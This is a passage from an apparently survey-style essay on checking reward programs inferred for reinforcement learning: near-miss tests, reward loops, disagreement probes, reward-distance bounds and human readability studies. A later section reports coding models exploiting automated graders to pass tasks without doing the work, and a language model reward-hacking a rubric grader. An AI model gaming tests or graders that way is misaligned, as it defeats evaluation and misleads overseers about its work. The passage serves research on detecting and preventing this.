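| Ant | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 5.07 |
| Allegro hand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 23.70 |
| Quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.27 |

ELEMENTAL did better than Eureka on eight of the nine tasks, by 42.3% on average. That average includes one task scored as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced working code for it. Without that task, the average would be about 35%. All scores are the best of three attempts. ELEMENTAL took 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for Eureka.

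To see whether the language model had memorised published rewards, the researchers changed the ant task. ELEMENTAL outscored Eureka when the ant had to run backwards (9.30 to 5.62), when the order of the state variables was reversed (8.47 to 5.96), and when gravity was reduced (5.89 to 4.39).

In ELEMENTAL, the model uses the pictures to help decide which features to write, but the features are computed from the simulator's variables. The method therefore solves the problem of choosing features but leaves open how a robot with only a camera would measure them.

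### Search for observations and rewards together

A good reward may not be enough if the agent can't observe what the reward depends on. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) search for two programs at once, one that computes the agent's observations from the simulator's state and one that computes its reward. Their system, LIMEN, has a language model revise earlier pairs of programs, trains agents on each new pair and keeps a varied collection of the best pairs. It uses no demonstrations, but it needs a measure of success.

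After trying 30 candidates per task, the researchers retrained agents on the best pair with ten random seeds. The agents succeeded 99%, 99% and 85% of the time in three grid worlds of increasing difficulty, 48% when a four-legged robot had to recover from pushes, and 45% when an arm had to follow a moving target.

When the search could change only the reward, success on the two harder grid tasks fell to 19% and 1%. The default observations showed the squares around the agent but not how objects related to one another. On the arm task, the reward-only search reached 70% success, better than the joint search. Changing only the observations gave 0%. The researchers suspect that the joint search gave the arm too many inputs.

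The search isn't reliable on hard problems. Two of five runs on the hardest grid task found pairs with success rates of 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

### When the symbols miss what matters

LIMEN can add an observation only if the simulator's state contains the information. FLORA's programs are more limited, because they receive only the movement of visible points. If one robot unscrews a bulb gently and another squeezes it almost hard enough to break the glass, but the points move in the same way, every possible program gives both robots the same potential.

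The same failure can occur with the other vocabularies. A pool program without a detector for spin can't reward spin directly, and inverse reinforcement learning can't weight a feature that nobody wrote. The program may compute its reward exactly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

*TaRL* (2026) argues that visual rewards cannot capture every desired outcome of tasks that depend on contact, such as assembly and tool use, so it learns rewards from demonstrations recorded with touch sensors instead. Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch to FLORA as well, mainly to handle hidden objects. Someone still has to realise that force matters before recording it, and a video of the squeezed bulb would look like a success.

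## Check the program before and after training an agent on it

A reward program can rank every stored trajectory correctly and still train an agent that fails, as GRACE's did on OpenMatchingDoor. Someone who has inferred a program can test it in five ways, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations and near misses | Programs that fit only the examples, or reward almost finishing | Mistakes nobody thought to include |
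| Search for loops | Reward an agent can collect again and again | One-off shortcuts |
| Situations where candidate programs disagree | Differences the demonstrations never exposed | Faults that all the candidates share |
| Train an agent and watch it | Exploits nobody predicted | Exploits this agent was too weak to find |
| Altered environments | Programs that suit one layout, and agents that learned the wrong goal | Changes nobody tried |

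### Near misses

The first step is to set aside some demonstrations before the search begins. The finished program should rank these above other trajectories. Trajectories from random agents make this a weak test because their mistakes are so crude. Changing one thing in a good run produces better negative trajectories.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the coded graders of two benchmarks in which AI agents operate software. Researchers also use these graders as rewards. AppWorld's graders rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. Abrich then repeated the last change in 48 correct runs, for instance by sending a colleague the same payment request twice. In six of these runs, the repeat altered the stored data but the grader still passed the run because it didn't count the requests. Adding a count to each grader fixed all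 six cases without rejecting a correct run. WorkArena's form grader, when called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in a field the task hadn't mentioned.

These graders check that the requested change happened, but they don't reliably check that nothing else changed. Inferred reward programs are likely to have the same gap, since people usually choose predicates for things that should happen. In DoorKey, useful edits would be stopping one square short of the goal, picking up the key twice, or closing the door again after unlocking it.

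Some edits do no harm, so someone has to check what an edit did before blaming the program. In 33 of Abrich's 48 repeats, the application recorded no additional change. Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts don't show how common such gaps are.

A person can rank the good and edited runs, and a single number can then summarise how well the program agrees. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose

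$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the program rank the same way and $Q$ the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the program ties, and $Y_0$ those that only the person ties. Without ties, this is the score that the Gran Turismo search used to filter programs.

Their driving example shows why the list should include gambles as well as single runs. A program gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the program ranks that driver above a parked car, while a person would probably prefer the parked car. The program orders five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.67, but it would score a perfect 1 on the three single outcomes alone.

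The list can be short if the runs are varied. In a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

### Loops that pay

Suppose a DoorKey program gives 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.1 for dropping it, with a discount of 0.99. An agent that alternates between the two forever gets

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.99 \times 0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} = \frac{0.401}{0.0199} \approx 20$$

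The numerator is the value of one round, and the denominator accounts for a new round starting every two steps. Reaching the goal is worth 1.

Raising the cost of dropping the key to 0.5 seems to cancel the reward for picking it up. However, the penalty comes one step later, so the discount shrinks it to 0.495. Each round still leaves 0.005, and endless repetition is worth about 0.25. The exact condition for this loop to earn nothing is

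$$\text{pickup} + 0.99 \times \text{drop} \le 0$$

so dropping the key must cost at least 0.506, rounded up. The symbolic constraint that Zhou and Li wrote for DoorKey omits the 0.99 and therefore permits the leftover.

The leftover is probably harmless here, because an agent that picks up the key once and keeps it gets 0.5. Repeating the loop beats keeping the key only if the penalty for dropping it is less than 0.495. But the condition covers only the fastest loop. If the penalty is 0.506 and the agent carries the key for ten steps before dropping it, the discounted penalty is 0.458 and the agent gains 0.042 from the round. Potential-based shaping also prevents gains from these slower loops.

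In a small environment, a computer can find all such loops at once by planning the best policy under the program. Booth and colleagues tested their experts' rewards this way in the grid world where an agent must drink before it can eat. One expert gave a reward of 0.3 for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

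For a larger environment, one can look for loops by planning over the program's own predicates and memory, assuming that any event can happen at any time. Some of the loops found will be impossible, such as unlocking the same door twice, and a person can dismiss those.

The calculation requires the discount and the rules for ending a run as well as the program. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications and found that only one fully described its reward, discount, ending conditions and time step. The other nine did not give readers enough information to check for loops.

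### Situations where the candidates disagree

A search often ends with several programs that fit the demonstrations about equally well. Suppose one rewards the agent for being at the goal and another for being at the goal with the key. A simulator can place the agent at the goal without the key, and a person can say whether the task is done.

Showing the person two runs that the candidate programs rank differently is better than looking for different reward amounts, because programs can give different amounts and still favour the same behaviour. To find such runs, one can plan with each candidate or briefly train an agent on it, then score the resulting trajectories with all the other candidates.

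The most useful situations for testing a reward may not look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes new environments to a reward's designer. In driving experiments with a simulated designer, its proposals led to better rewards than random environments or ones that looked hard. In one case, the reward caused the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

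When there is nobody to ask, the agent can be cautious instead. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. The agent infers which other rewards the designer could have intended when writing it, then plans to avoid risk in new environments, such as those with unfamiliar terrain. The programs left over from a search could serve as these possible rewards. This fails if all the programs lack the same needed predicate, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

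### Train an agent and watch it

Many people go straight to this check. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight driving publications whose authors described their process to the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

A bad result can come from the reward or from the training, and comparing the agent's return with the expert's under the program helps to show which. If the agent gets a higher return than the expert but behaves badly, the program is wrong. If it gets a lower return, the training was inadequate and the program may still be correct. Booth and colleagues found a reward with which one learning algorithm kept the agent fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps, while another did so for only 107. This is a reason to try a second algorithm before rejecting a program.

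A good score under the program means little by itself, so someone should watch the runs and measure something the program doesn't compute, at several points in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model with a grader that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time. Performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. A single test at step 200 would have missed the decline. With a grader that agreed 92% of the time, performance improved until the end of training. These graders were language models, but a coded reward can produce the same pattern.

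### Move the program, then the agent

Training a new agent in an altered environment tests the program, while moving the old agent there without retraining tests what that agent learned.

Rewards often fail the first test. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts they studied had written a reward with the right optimal policy for the easier layouts, where food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% had for layouts where they were in opposite corners. One of these rewards gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward was to go and eat if the food was three steps from the water, but to stay at the water if the food was nine steps away. The agent becomes thirsty again after ten steps on average, so after the longer walk it would have had little time to eat.

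The second test is for goal misgeneralisation, where the agent learns to pursue something other than the reward. Inspecting the program cannot reveal this problem. The essay *Reward Function Design* distinguishes it from reward hacking, where the reward function itself rewards unwanted behaviour. Suppose the DoorKey goal is always in the bottom right corner during training. An agent may learn to go to that corner, and the program will reward it correctly every time. If someone then moves the goal, the agent may still walk to the empty corner.

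The essay gives the example that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would produce a high reward in their brain. An agent can therefore pursue something other than what its reward function rewards, even when the reward function is correct.

### How agents exploit coded rewards

An agent in a grid world may be too weak to find a program's worst faults. Language models that write software better show what a strong agent can do, since their rewards often come from automated tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model tested tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them, mostly on hard tasks.

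In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to pass 1,860 tasks without doing the work. This exposed exploitable graders in 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the share was 53%.

They then had a weaker model search for exploits and repair them, over and over, in 102 tasks. Afterwards, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, tried to cheat:

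| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded without seeing the grader's code | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Attempts that succeeded with the code | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 91.2% |

The repairs blocked most of the exploits that the model could find without the code, and they harmed few honest solutions. But access to the code still gave the attacker a large advantage. If people can read a reward program, a language-model agent can too, so developers should prevent the agent from accessing the source.

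Repairing tasks by hand also takes time. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another coding benchmark, repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared hidden tests, language-model judges and checks for edited test files as ways to catch cheating, and found that the right choice depends on whether one wants to limit the damage or find every case.

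### Can people find faults by reading the code?

Sapora and colleagues call rewards written as code "inherently interpretable and verifiable". The claim that they are verifiable is easier to defend. If a program rewards only pickups, drops and the goal, one line of arithmetic proves that the quick key-dropping loop earns nothing in any grid. This can't be proved so easily for a neural reward. Someone who finds a fault in a program can usually also find the line responsible and change it, as Abrich did by adding the missing counts.

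Finding the fault by reading is harder. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. When they had only the reward functions and a ranked set of example runs, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. When they also saw the agreement score, they chose correctly 93% of the time. These rewards depended only on hunger and thirst, so the difficulty can't be due to long code.

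In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone could see the total reward for each run in 15 ranked pairs, but only six people saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The result favors showing the score, but the size of the difference is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

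A larger study tested formulas in temporal logic, which people often recommend as readable specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a formula would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. People chose the correct answer out of three 45% of the time. They tended to approve formulas, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Rewriting the formulas in English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed such formulas were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

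However, when 15 non-experts in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) saw small tables of rewards and chose which of three videos matched, they were right 91% of the time. But the tasks were deterministic and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so one of the main sources of error was missing. Another 15 people wrote reward tables themselves, and only 47% of those tables were correct.

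These studies used tables, weights and formulas. Generated Python can be much longer, and a function called "door unlocked" may contain a faulty test that a reader has no reason to look for. Comments can also mislead, as one does in GRACE's program for Hopper. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) develops tools for inspecting neural rewards and warns that such tools can create a false sense of security. Readable code seems to carry the same risk. On this evidence, readability helps more with fixing a fault than with finding it.

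### How close two rewards must be

Let $R$ be the reward a person wants and $\hat R$ the inferred program. If the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$ on any step, the return of any policy differs by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{\hat R}$ be the best policies for each reward. Then

$$J(\pi_R, R) - J(\pi_{\hat R}, R) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This is because scoring $\pi_R$ with $\hat R$ instead of $R$ lowers its return by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The policy $\pi_{\hat R}$ does at least as well as $\pi_R$ under $\hat R$, and scoring $\pi_{\hat R}$ with $R$ instead lowers its return by at most the same amount.

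With a discount of 0.99, the right-hand side is $200\epsilon$. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and a loss of 0.1 is acceptable, the program must be within 0.0005 of the true reward on every step, including steps the expert never takes.

A small average error guarantees much less. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the goal, and the program also gives 0.5 for each pickup and −0.1 for each drop. On an expert's 40-step run, the two differ only at the single pickup, so the average error is 0.0125. But the program still gives the loop a total reward of 20, when its true reward is 0.

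This bound can also be far too pessimistic, because doubling a reward changes its numbers but not which policies are best. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart numerically and still rank all policies identically, or be arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite orders, like a tiny reward and its negative.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) therefore introduces a distance called EPIC, which first removes potential-based shaping and then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards:

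$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. The paper proves that the distance gives an upper limit on regret, the return lost by optimising one reward when the other is the true one. A large distance doesn't prove there will be a loss. For example, if all policies in an environment have the same return, optimising the wrong reward loses nothing. *STARC* (2023) proposes distances that take the environment's rules into account and bound the worst-case regret from below as well as above.

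It is much harder to rule out exploitation altogether. *STARC* cites a theorem that two rewards must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each step, weighted by the reward for that step. Unless the same changes in those frequencies raise both returns, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Almost any imperfect program can therefore reward a change for the worse, though the loss may be tiny. *STARC* also cites a result that, under certain assumptions, optimising a program that omits something the true reward depends on can be arbitrarily bad.

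These distances are useful for comparing the candidates that survive a search, even though nobody can compute a candidate's distance to a reward that exists only in a person's head. If two candidates are very close, it hardly matters which one trains the agent. The person should see the runs on which they differ if they are far apart.
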